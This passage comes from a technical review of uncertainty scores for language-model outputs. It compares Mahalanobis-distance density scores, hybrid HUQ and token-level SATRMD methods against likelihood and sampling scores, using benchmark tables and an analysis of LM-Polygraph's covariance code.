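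MSP also has a statistical advantage, because the model computes the probability of each letter directly, while a score that counts agreement among samples has to estimate it. Suppose the model gives its preferred letter a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.7 on another. MSP always ranks the first answer as less uncertain. A sampling-based score that draws five answers per question and counts how many give the preferred letter ranks the two questions correctly about 66% of the time, ties them 24% of the time and reverses them 10% of the time. Grouping answers by meaning can't help, because the letters "A" and "B" are not paraphrases of each other.

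Sampling is still useful when a provider returns only text. For GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024, Vashurin and colleagues compared sampling-based scores with prompts that ask the model to state its confidence. The best sampling-based scores reached 0.36 on CoQA and 0.60 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.28 and 0.55 for the best prompts. On MMLU, the prompts scored higher, at 0.44 compared with 0.32.

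### The mathematics exception

On GSM8K, all three density scores clearly beat random rejection with both models. Their PRRs range from 0.29 to 0.39. They also beat the degree matrix score with both models, and perplexity with Mistral. But they do worse than the best score for each model, which is CCP for Mistral (0.53) and HUQ-MD for Stable LM (0.50).

The density scores' means for question answering depend heavily on this one dataset. Without it, MD would average −0.07 for Mistral and −0.06 for Stable LM, and RMD would average −0.10 and −0.09. Only RDE would stay above zero, at 0.07 and 0.03, because of its modest success on MMLU.

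Vashurin and colleagues do not explain the exception. One difference is that the reference solutions in GSM8K average 129 tokens, compared with three or four for the other question datasets. A wrong answer to a trivia question can look just like a right one, because "1932" and "1933" are both ordinary years. A worked solution contains more evidence for a density score to use. Hard problems need more steps, and a model that goes wrong may repeat itself or write something that doesn't look like a solution.

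Length could explain part of this. MSP penalises long outputs and perplexity doesn't, so comparing them roughly indicates whether long solutions are more often wrong. MSP does much better than perplexity for Mistral (0.47 compared with 0.31) but worse for Stable LM (0.35 compared with 0.43). MD is also weaker for Stable LM, which is consistent with MD partly measuring length, but two models are too few to settle the question. Long outputs are not enough for density scores to work, because these scores fail on summaries and translations of about 30 tokens.

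### Summaries and translations

The next table uses AlignScore for summaries and COMET for translations. The first number is again for Mistral and the second for Stable LM.

| Score | XSum summaries | French–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.06 / −0.09 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.50 |
| Perplexity | −0.15 / 0.02 | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.49 / 0.38 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
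| SAR | 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.50 |
| Degree matrix | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.29 | 0.34 / 0.41 |
| MD | 0.10 / 0.03 | −0.05 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| RMD | 0.05 / 0.10 | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.08 |
| RDE | −0.04 / −0.59 | −0.09 / −0.02 | −0.16 / 0.04 |

Sampling-based scores have their clearest advantage on summaries. Semantic entropy and the degree matrix score reach about 0.3 with both models, while MSP and perplexity are near or below zero. RMD also beats both likelihood scores for Stable LM, but only because those two do so badly.

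Likelihood failed here, but Ren and colleagues found that perplexity predicted human ratings of BBC summaries better than RMD did. Their model had been fine-tuned on BBC articles, whereas Mistral and Stable LM wrote summaries without fine-tuning or examples. The summaries here also got very low grades, with an average AlignScore of 0.07 for Mistral and 0.03 for Stable LM on a scale from 0 to 1. The PRRs may therefore depend on a few summaries with higher grades, which could also be why RDE falls as low as −0.59.

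In translation, likelihood scores do about as well as sampling-based ones when COMET is the quality metric. Perplexity is slightly better than SAR for Mistral but worse for Stable LM. With AlignScore, the scores that compare sampled translations by entailment do best. The density scores remain close to zero with either metric.

### How the hybrid HUQ works

*Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) presents hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) for classifiers that detect toxic comments and similar content. These classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar texts, which a density score can detect, and on familiar but ambiguous texts, for which HUQ uses the classifier's own probabilities.

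The method computes a density score $U_E$, such as MD, and a probability-based score $U_A$, such as one minus the largest class probability. It replaces both by ranks. $R(u,D)$ is the rank of a value $u$ among the scores of a stored set of texts $D$. The method then applies one of three rules:

$$U_{\mathrm{HUQ}}=\begin{cases}R(U_A,D_{\mathrm{ID}}) & \text{if } U_E\le\delta_{\min}\text{ and }U_A\le\delta_{\max}\\[2pt] R(U_A,D) & \text{if } U_E\le\delta_{\min}\text{ and }U_A>\delta_{\max}\\[2pt] (1-\alpha)R(U_E,D)+\alpha R(U_A,D) & \text{if } U_E>\delta_{\min}\end{cases}$$

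The threshold $\delta_{\min}$ separates familiar texts from unfamiliar ones, and $\delta_{\max}$ separates clear texts from ambiguous ones. $D_{\mathrm{ID}}$ contains only the familiar texts in $D$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the classifier's probabilities count for an unfamiliar text.

Suppose $D$ holds 100 texts, 60 of them familiar. A new text that is familiar and clear is ranked only among those 60. If its $U_A$ exceeds that of 30 of them, it scores 30, even if it would rank 45th among all 100. A familiar but ambiguous text whose $U_A$ exceeds that of 95 of the 100 scores 95. An unfamiliar text with a density rank of 90 and a probability rank of 20 scores 55 if the weight $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 83 if $\alpha$ is 0.1.

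Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the hybrid with MD on eight classification datasets and two models. The hybrid beat both of its components in 12 of the 16 combinations, and MD alone beat the class probabilities in eight. MD is much weaker in text generation, so there is less to gain from adding it.

### What density adds to the hybrid

The version for text generation is simpler. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.ppl_md* computes the plain average of two ranks:

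$$U=\tfrac12\big(R(\text{perplexity})+R(\mathrm{MD})\big)$$

In this code, each rank is the fraction of stored training values less than or equal to the new value. The code has no thresholds or adjustable weight, and it uses perplexity rather than MSP as its likelihood score. The method is nearly the same as the percentile sum that Ren and colleagues used, but its ranks come from training examples, so the software can score a new output on its own.

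HUQ-MD also scores close to perplexity on several benchmark datasets. For both Mistral and Stable LM, its PRR is within 0.01 of perplexity's on CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, and on both translation datasets when COMET is the grader. With Stable LM on MMLU, for example, both have a PRR of 0.41, while MSP has 0.52. HUQ-MD does better than perplexity on GSM8K, at 0.48 compared with 0.31 for Mistral and 0.50 compared with 0.43 for Stable LM.

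It is surprising that adding MD does no harm on the other datasets. If two ranks vary equally and are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation of their average with quality is

$$r=\frac{r_{\text{perplexity}}+r_{\mathrm{MD}}}{\sqrt2}$$

An uninformative second rank should therefore lower the correlation by about 29%. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the plain average's performance because PRR is not a correlation. The translation results in the table use COMET for Mistral and ROUGE-L for Vicuna and LLaMA-2.

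| Model and dataset | Perplexity | MD | Expected | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Stable LM, GSM8K | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, French–English | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Vicuna, German–English | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2, French–English | 0.40 | −0.14 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

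On GSM8K, the hybrid gains about as much as two unrelated, equally weighted scores should. In the 2023 translation tests, it loses about as much as expected. But on TriviaQA and translation with Mistral, it performs about as it would without the density score, probably because the MD ranks were almost constant or had very little weight.

The LM-Polygraph software could produce nearly constant ranks. Hidden states have several thousand coordinates, so 1,000 reference examples leave many directions without variance. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* handles this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The constant starts at $10^{-15}$ and increases by powers of ten until no eigenvalue is negative. In directions without variance, the code divides the squared deviation by this constant, so a constant ten times larger makes that part of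 the squared distance ten times smaller.

The hybrid compares new outputs with a Gaussian fitted to all the training examples, but its stored distances come from comparing 30% of those examples with a Gaussian fitted to the other 70%. If the two fits differ in scale, every new output could fall below, or above, all the stored distances and get the same rank. The hybrid would then add the same number to every score, which would leave the perplexity ranking unchanged. This is only a possible explanation, and the benchmark may have used a different version of the code.

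In the larger benchmark, MD therefore makes a real difference only on GSM8K. With Mistral, combining it with perplexity in the hybrid score HUQ-MD raises perplexity's result to 0.48, but MSP reaches 0.47 without reference data. The case for HUQ-MD is stronger with Stable LM, where the best score without a density component reaches only 0.45. On summaries, HUQ-MD can do worse than either of its parts. For Mistral with AlignScore, it gets −0.35, compared with −0.15 for perplexity and 0.10 for MD. Averaged over the four question datasets, HUQ-MD is 0.01 below MSP with both models.

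### Do other groups find the same?

In Wang and colleagues' 2025 test on invented entities, which used only one kind of question, the scores rank similarly when people grade the answers, with MD well behind perplexity and semantic entropy.

In 2026, Agnimo and colleagues ran a broader benchmark of 46 scores, including density scores and a rank combination of perplexity and MD. They used three open models (Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 7B and 13B chat versions of LLaMA-2), with 1,000 examples per dataset for fitting and about 2,000 for testing. One dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers in which people marked passages that the supplied documents do not support. The others test short and long answers about Wikipedia topics, and whether a model declines to answer questions about things that don't exist.

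They found that the relation between uncertainty and hallucination varies widely and is often weak. The ranking of the scores changed substantially between tasks and models, although several poor scores stayed near the bottom. This agrees with the LM-Polygraph benchmarks, in which no score is best on every dataset. However, the implementation follows LM-Polygraph and could share its faults, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence. All three models also date from 2023.

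For newer models, there is more evidence on sampling than on density. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, evaluated 21 methods on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and on DeepSeek-V3. They tested answers to questions from TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval (programming problems), with and without written reasoning. The degree matrix score and a related score, which estimates how many different meanings the samples contain, did best overall.

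This supports Vashurin and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, but the two studies may differ on mathematics. In the older benchmark, both scores did worse than MSP on GSM8K, where the samples were full worked solutions. Ou and colleagues also found that how useful a method is depends on the task and on whether the model writes out its reasoning, so the methods that did best overall in their study may not be best for every task.

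## Why do density scores fail within a task, and do token-level versions repair them?

Density scores fail within a task mainly because a wrong answer to a familiar question often looks no more unusual than a right one. The usual fitting method makes this worse because it averages over tokens and estimates a covariance from too few examples. A 2025 method measures distances token by token, uses only good answers as its reference and trains a regression on the distances. When training and test questions come from the same dataset, it beats maximum sequence probability (MSP) and the sampling-based scores on most datasets. Most of that advantage disappears on new tasks, and in a 2026 retest a simpler trained classifier did slightly better on average.

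### Familiar questions with wrong answers

A density score can rank answers by quality only if bad answers lie farther from the reference mean than good ones. This often holds between datasets, but there is little reason to expect it within one. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) of the input separated Reddit stories from BBC articles almost perfectly but did not predict the quality of the BBC summaries. An input score has the same value whatever the model writes, so it can only identify hard questions, not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

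Output scores have more information to use, because a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is right. SAPLMA, a method from 2023, trains a small neural network to predict correctness from the hidden state of one token. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, the 2025 paper by Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues that introduced the token-level method, tested SAPLMA on Llama 3.1 8B and reported a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.522 on TriviaQA. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, which used other models, the Mahalanobis distance (MD) did worse than random rejection on the same dataset.

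MD can miss such information because variation in uninformative directions obscures it, as in the 2021 comparison of photographs. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and wrong answers differ from right ones by three standard deviations along one of them. A classifier that used only this coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.98. The MD of wrong answers is higher by $3^2=9$ on average, but MD has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2\times4096}\approx91$ across texts, so its AUROC is only 0.53.

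RMD is meant to cancel this noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a large improvement over plain MD for vision-language models that locate items on a screen. Across five combinations of model and dataset, AUROCs ranged from 0.386 to 0.506 for MD and from 0.681 to 0.859 for RMD. This evidence applies only partly to text generation, because the models' answers are screen positions. The paper also describes its Mahalanobis score as class-conditional, meaning it fits a distribution to each labelled class, and the labels may have helped. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, RMD was hardly better than MD.

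### What averaging over tokens loses

For decoder-only models, the density scores in *LM-Polygraph* average the hidden states and compute one distance for that average. Token-level versions instead compute a distance for each token and average the distances.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens with one coordinate each, and the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their average then has a variance of 0.1. A mistake that moves one token by 5 moves the average by 0.5, which raises the expected MD of the average by $0.5^2/0.1=2.5$. It also raises the expected average of the ten token MDs by $25/10=2.5$. But without a mistake, the MD of the average has a standard deviation of 1.41, while the average of the token MDs has a standard deviation of only 0.45. The same increase is therefore 1.8 standard deviations for the MD of the average and 5.6 for the average of the token MDs.

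Shifts in opposite directions can cancel in the average of the hidden states, as in Hofmann and colleagues' toy example, but they still raise the average token distance. Real tokens in an answer are not independent, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates of how much a real score would improve.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues compared the two approaches layer by layer on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The distances based on averaged hidden states had PRRs near or below zero in most cases. GSM8K was again the exception, but even there they did no better than MSP. Taking the averages from inner layers didn't help. Token-level MD did better on every dataset except SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries, and usually did best in the middle layers.

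This result suggests that averaging is a cause but doesn't isolate it, because the token-level version also fits its Gaussian only to good answers and uses many more vectors. Averaging distances also dilutes a mistake, though less than averaging hidden states does. One wrong year in a 30-token answer gets only a thirtieth of the weight in the score.

### Which texts should count as normal?

According to Vashurin and colleagues, density methods need access to the model's training data. Ren and colleagues had this data because they trained or fine-tuned their models themselves. The training data for general-purpose models is usually secret, so the LM-Polygraph benchmark uses examples from each test dataset instead. A large distance then means that an answer is unusual for the dataset, but not necessarily for the model.

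Access to the real training data might not solve the problem. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues argue that a model probably performs unevenly on its own training data, and poorly on some tasks. They therefore use a set of answers known to be good as the reference.

A reference set of the model's ungraded answers includes the model's mistakes, which can even make the score rate wrong answers as more normal than right ones. Suppose right answers are centered on 0 along some axis and wrong answers on 1, with the same small spread. If 80% of the reference answers are wrong, the reference mean is 0.8, so right answers are about 0.8 from it and wrong ones only about 0.2. If the reference set contains only right answers, its mean is 0 and the score correctly rates right answers as more normal.

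Choosing good answers for the reference set helped consistently across the datasets. It helped most on MedQUAD (medical questions with long answers) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), where it raised the PRR of the token-level distances by 0.2 to 0.3. This is the clearest evidence that the reference set contributes to the failure. However, the repaired score needs graded answers even before any regression is fitted, whereas the original density scores need no grades.

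### Why 1,000 examples cannot determine the covariance

The covariance matrix that MD inverts comes from $n$ reference vectors $h_i$ with mean $\bar h$:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^{\top}$$

Each term in the sum varies along a single direction, and the $n$ deviations add up to zero, so together they span at most $n-1$ dimensions. The hidden states of Mistral 7B have 4,096 coordinates. With 1,000 examples, at most 999 directions have a non-zero estimated variance and at least 3,097 have none, so the matrix has no inverse.

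With the small constant $\varepsilon$ that LM-Polygraph adds to the diagonal, and ignoring rounding errors, the squared distance becomes

$$\mathrm{MD}_\varepsilon(h)=\sum_{d=1}^{n-1}\frac{l_d^{2}}{\lambda_d+\varepsilon}+\frac{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $l_d$ and $\lambda_d$ are the displacement and variance along the directions that the reference examples span, and $r$ is the part of the displacement that lies outside them. For every reference example $r$ is zero, but for a new text it almost never is. If $\lVert r\rVert^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the last term is 10,000, while the other 999 directions typically add about 1 each. The score then mostly measures how poorly a combination of the 1,000 reference vectors can reproduce the new vector. That may still say something about unfamiliarity, but it no longer weighs each direction by how much normal texts vary along it.

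Rounding errors determine the size of the constant, because the code raises it until no eigenvalue is negative. In exact arithmetic the missing variances would be zero, but rounding turns them into small positive and negative values. The code converts the matrix to double precision only afterwards, to invert it. Suppose the rounding errors lie between −0.00009 and 0.00009. The code would then choose 0.0001, and the corrected values would range from 0.00001 to 0.00019. After inversion, some of these directions would count about 19 times as much as others purely because of rounding.

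For RMD, the software chooses separate constants for the reference and background matrices. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.relative_mahalanobis_distance* uses the same inversion routine for both. If the constants are 0.0001 and 0.001 and $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is 1 in both cases, the last terms are 10,000 and 1,000, so the subtraction removes little of the noise it is meant to cancel. The code takes square roots before subtracting, so the actual values would be 100 and about 32. In the benchmark, MD and RMD had nearly identical PRRs on TriviaQA and GSM8K with both models, as expected if the reference term dominated. However, the benchmark may have used another version of the code, and the two scores could agree for other reasons.

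Robust density estimation (RDE) partly tests this explanation. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rde* reduces each vector to 100 components before it fits the covariance, so 1,000 examples give ten per dimension. In the benchmark, RDE beat MD on MMLU but not on summaries, and its score remained slightly below zero on TriviaQA. Ren and colleagues fitted their summarisation Gaussians to 10,000 examples with roughly 1,000 coordinates, so their matrices could have full rank, but input RMD still failed to rank the BBC summaries. Too few examples can therefore distort the distances, but fixing the rank alone doesn't make the distances good measures of quality.

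A full-rank covariance estimate can still be inaccurate. With Gaussian data in $D$ dimensions and $n$ examples to estimate the covariance, the average MD of a new text is too large by a factor of about $n/(n-D)$. For $D=4096$, this factor is 5.5 with 5,000 examples, 1.7 with 10,000 and 1.04 with 100,000. The increase comes from underestimating the variance in some directions, which changes the ranking of texts, whereas a uniform increase would not.

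Token-level distances ease the shortage of training vectors because each answer supplies many. In GSM8K, 2,000 training questions with solutions of about 130 tokens give about 260,000 token vectors before any selection. MMLU gives at most 15,000 from 5,000 questions because the experiment limited answers to three tokens. Vectors from the same answer also resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent vectors.

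### How the token-level method works

The method of Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues starts with a set of prompts and the model's graded answers to them. The grades can come from comparison with reference answers, from people or from a larger language model. The method splits the prompts into two parts, $T_1$ and $T_2$.

From $T_1$, the method keeps the hidden states of all tokens in answers that pass a quality threshold. On SciQ (science exam questions), CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K, only fully correct answers pass. On the other datasets, answers need an AlignScore above 0.3. For every layer $l$, the method computes the mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$ of the kept vectors. The distance of an answer $y$ with $N$ tokens at that layer is

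$$U_l(y)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big)^{\top}\Sigma_l^{-1}\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big)$$

where $h_l(t_i)$ is the hidden state of token $t_i$. The RMD version subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, which it fits to all tokens the model generates for a set of background prompts.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this gives 32 distances for each answer. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and therefore similar distances, which would make a regression on all 32 unstable. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses them into ten numbers $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$ that retain most of the variation. A linear regression then predicts the negative of the answer's quality:

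$$U(y)=w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{10}w_j z_j+w_P\,P(y\mid x)$$

The last term, the sequence probability, is optional. The regression learns its weights from $T_2$ because answers used to fit a Gaussian lie artificially close to its centre. Once the weights are fixed, the method refits the Gaussians on both parts.

The paper calls the trained score SATRMD if it uses RMD and SATMD if it uses plain MD. SATRMD+MSP adds the sequence probability as a feature. The hybrid HUQ-SATRMD instead combines SATRMD and the sequence probability by the HUQ rules, with the thresholds and weight tuned on $T_2$.

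A plain density score always rises with distance, but SATRMD's regression can give a layer's distance a negative weight, so that a large distance there counts as evidence of a good answer. The regression can therefore use informative features even when their plain sum points in the wrong direction, as in Saghir's experiment with hateful messages. It also makes SATRMD a trained classifier that takes distances as inputs, so it is no longer strictly a density score.

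### Which choices matter

The other settings matter less than the choice of good answers. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues varied the AlignScore threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 and found little effect except on MedQUAD, where 0.3 was clearly best. They suggest that a low threshold lets bad answers into the reference set and a high one excludes good ones. Using more than five PCA components made little difference.

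The method also works with fairly few graded answers. The main experiments used 5,000 training prompts for the datasets with short answers and 2,000 for most of the others. With 200 to 500, results were only slightly lower, except on SamSum and MedQUAD. On MedQUAD, GSM8K and MMLU, fewer than 200 were enough to beat MSP by a wide margin. This is plausible because the regression learns only about a dozen weights, although the covariance matrices still require many token vectors.

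Adding the sequence probability to the regression usually helped, but on SciQ with Llama it lowered SATMD from 0.385 to 0.178, even though MSP alone reached 0.582. A linear regression minimises squared error, so it can fit the grades reasonably well and still rank the answers badly. With the probability included, MD had a slightly better average rank than RMD for Llama (2.50 versus 2.56), although the paper describes RMD as a consistent improvement over MD.

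### Results within a dataset

The table gives PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B. The quality metric is accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU, and AlignScore for the other datasets. PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research. SAR had the best average rank of the sampling-based scores in this study.

| Dataset | MSP | SAR | SAPLMA | SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP | HUQ-SATRMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.128 | 0.044 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.187 |
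| SamSum | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.313 | 0.282 | 0.408 | 0.297 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.096 | 0.154 | 0.179 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| PubMedQA | −0.011 | 0.032 | 0.155 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.211 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.192 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.465 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.450 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
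| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| GSM8K | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.284 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |
| Mean | 0.301 | 0.282 | 0.314 | 0.350 | 0.441 | 0.410 |

Even without the sequence probability, SATRMD is far better than the density scores in the LM-Polygraph benchmark. It clearly beats MSP on GSM8K (0.606 to 0.380) and MedQUAD. But it loses to MSP on TriviaQA (0.394 to 0.687), CoQA and SciQ, the three datasets with short answers in the model's own words.

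SATRMD+MSP keeps most of the strengths of both. Its average rank among the 14 scores in the main comparison is 2.94, where 1 would mean first place every time. The hybrid averages 3.44, SAPLMA 5.50, SAR 6.50, MSP 7.81 and semantic entropy 8.38. Five datasets count twice in these averages, once with ROUGE-L and once with AlignScore. All five have long outputs, where MSP tends to be weak, so the ranks somewhat overstate how far MSP trails in general. MSP still beats SATRMD+MSP on CoQA and SciQ.

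The gain on MMLU is surprisingly large. If SATRMD and MSP were unrelated and had equal weight, the rough formula for averaging two scores would predict a PRR of $(0.504+0.405)/\sqrt2=0.64$, but the regression reached 0.816. The two scores therefore seem to detect different errors there. The model may sometimes confidently write something other than an answer letter, which a distance could detect. With Gemma 2 9B, however, MSP alone scored 0.784 on MMLU and SATRMD+MSP scored 0.769, so combining the scores does not always bring a large gain on this format. Gemma's overall results are similar, with average ranks of 3.31 for SATRMD+MSP, 6.38 for SAR and 8.81 for MSP.

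### Individual claims

Long texts often mix true and false claims, so Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues also scored claims one at a time, in text generated by an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), the likelihood score that ignores uncertainty about wording, was the strongest of the methods that need no training.

| Score | AUROC | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|
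| Probability of the claim's tokens | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| CCP | 0.716 | 0.388 |
| SAPLMA | 0.489 | 0.166 |
| SATRMD | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| SATRMD+CCP | 0.739 | 0.414 |
| HUQ-SATRMD (with CCP) | 0.750 | 0.410 |

On its own, SATRMD barely beats the plain probability of the claim, even though it was trained on graded claims. Combining it with CCP adds 0.023 or 0.034 to CCP's AUROC, depending on how the two are combined. Density features therefore add some information about single claims, but most of the performance comes from CCP.

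### Results on datasets left out of training

A trained score is more useful if it works on tasks without graded answers. To test this, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues trained each method on 400 examples from every dataset except one and tested it on the remaining one. The table shows the PRR after training on the same dataset, then the PRR after training on the others. MSP has only one value because it needs no training.

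| Dataset | MSP | SAPLMA | SATRMD+MSP | HUQ-SATRMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.218 | 0.313 / 0.075 | 0.408 / 0.314 | 0.297 / 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.490 / 0.129 | 0.575 / 0.304 | 0.506 / 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.112 / 0.009 | 0.353 / 0.122 | 0.308 / 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.388 / 0.091 | 0.542 / 0.598 | 0.653 / 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.481 / −0.097 | 0.816 / 0.681 | 0.609 / 0.770 |

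SATRMD+MSP loses much of its advantage in this test. Its average rank among the eight scores is 3.00, behind MSP at 2.29, because it does worse than MSP on TruthfulQA and on some of the SamSum and MedQUAD comparisons. The distances that indicate a good medical answer apparently differ from those that indicate a good answer to a trick question, so weights learned on one mixture of tasks can work poorly on another.

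The hybrid has the best average rank, 1.71, but on SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA its PRRs are within 0.04 of MSP's, including those computed with ROUGE-L. They are close because the HUQ rules rank an answer by its sequence probability alone when the density part is low. The hybrid's larger gains over MSP are 0.06 on SciQ and 0.37 on MMLU. The MMLU result is impressive because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions, but that one dataset accounts for most of the hybrid's lead.

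### Does the advantage come from the distances or from the labels?

MSP, SAR and semantic entropy use no graded answers, while SATRMD is trained on hundreds or thousands of them. Beating those scores shows that grades are useful, but not that distances are the best way to use them. A fairer comparison is with SAPLMA, which is trained on the same grades but uses a hidden state directly as input.

In the 2025 experiments, SATRMD without the sequence probability beat SAPLMA in 13 of 16 comparisons on Llama but only 7 of 16 on Gemma. The distances therefore have no consistent advantage over the raw hidden state that SAPLMA uses. With the probability included, SATRMD won 15 comparisons on Llama and 11 on Gemma. SAPLMA never received the probability as an input, so part of SATRMD's lead comes from combining two kinds of score.

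SAPLMA was also a somewhat weak baseline, because it used only the middle layer while SATRMD used all layers. However, SATRMD compresses each layer into one distance, so it has less to overfit than SAPLMA's network, which takes thousands of inputs and has many weights to learn. This may be why SATRMD+MSP kept much more of its performance on new datasets than SAPLMA did.

SATRMD has since become a baseline for newer methods. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it alongside SAPLMA in tests on models that generate text by gradually refining it. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retested SATMD+MSP, which combines the plain-MD version with the sequence probability. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MGSM contains school mathematics problems in several languages,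 MATH contains harder problems, and SIVR is the paper's proposed method. The reported averages seem to cover more datasets than the table lists.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SATMD+MSP | SAPLMA | SIVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.837 | 0.895 |
| SciQ | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| MGSM | 0.588 | 0.660 | 0.908 | 0.810 | 0.890 |
| MATH | 0.692 | 0.736 | 0.714 | 0.799 | 0.791 |
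| MMLU | 0.497 | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.546 | 0.641 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.588 | 0.625 | 0.631 | 0.614 | 0.683 |
| Reported average | 0.658 | 0.692 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.809 |

SATMD+MSP again beats perplexity and semantic entropy on average. It also has the highest AUROC in the table on MGSM, which fits the good results of density scores on GSM8K. But SAPLMA has a higher average than SATMD+MSP, even without the sequence probability. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SAPLMA's lead is wider, at 0.747 to 0.712, and SATMD+MSP no longer has a better average rank than semantic entropy.

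The studies disagree most on MMLU, where SATMD+MSP had a PRR of 0.836 in the 2025 paper but an AUROC slightly below chance in the retest. The retest used the instruction-tuned version of the model, and perplexity was also at chance, so the set-up probably made MMLU harder for every score. Still, the disagreement shows that the trained distances' most striking success depends on how the model answers the questions.

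Srey and colleagues argue that summarising an answer by its last token or by an average discards useful patterns. In their example, a model writes that Praia is a city in Portugal (it is the capital of Cape Verde), and a measure of how much the hidden states vary between layers rises sharply at the word "Portugal". SIVR keeps such peaks. For each token it records two measures of variation across layers and the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and a small transformer reads the whole series. One of the measures captures changes in direction:

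$$c_t=1-\Big\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{h_l(t)}{\lVert h_l(t)\rVert}\Big\rVert$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers. The value is 0 if the token's hidden state points the same way at every layer and approaches 1 if the directions cancel out. Unlike MD, this doesn't require a reference mean or covariance estimated from other texts, but SIVR still needs graded answers to learn how the patterns relate to answer quality.

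SIVR had the best average rank on both Llama models, which is consistent with averaging over tokens still hurting SATMD's performance. But SIVR also uses different features and a more flexible classifier. Feeding SATMD's token distances into SIVR's small transformer would separate these effects.

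## How far do quality metrics and answer length change the verdict?

Which likelihood or sampling-based score ranks best often depends on the quality metric. The metric matters much less for density scores, which detect few bad answers within a task under any of the usual metrics. Many conflicts between metrics come from answer length, because length affects both the uncertainty scores and the grades.

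### The same outputs under two metrics

The LM-Polygraph benchmarks grade many outputs with two metrics. The table gives prediction rejection ratios (PRR) for LLaMA-2 from *LM-Polygraph* and for Stable LM from Vashurin and colleagues. Each row uses the same outputs and uncertainty score, so only the grades differ.

| Dataset and model | Score | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, LLaMA-2 | Mahalanobis distance (MD) | ROUGE-L: 0.31 | BERTScore: −0.30 |
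| | Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) | ROUGE-L: −0.25 | BERTScore: 0.24 |
| XSum, Stable LM | Conditional PMI | ROUGE-L: 0.61 | AlignScore: 0.04 |
| | Semantic entropy | ROUGE-L: 0.17 | AlignScore: 0.30 |
| German–English, Stable LM | Maximum sequence probability (MSP) | COMET: 0.50 | AlignScore: 0.11 |
| | Degree matrix | COMET: 0.41 | AlignScore: 0.31 |

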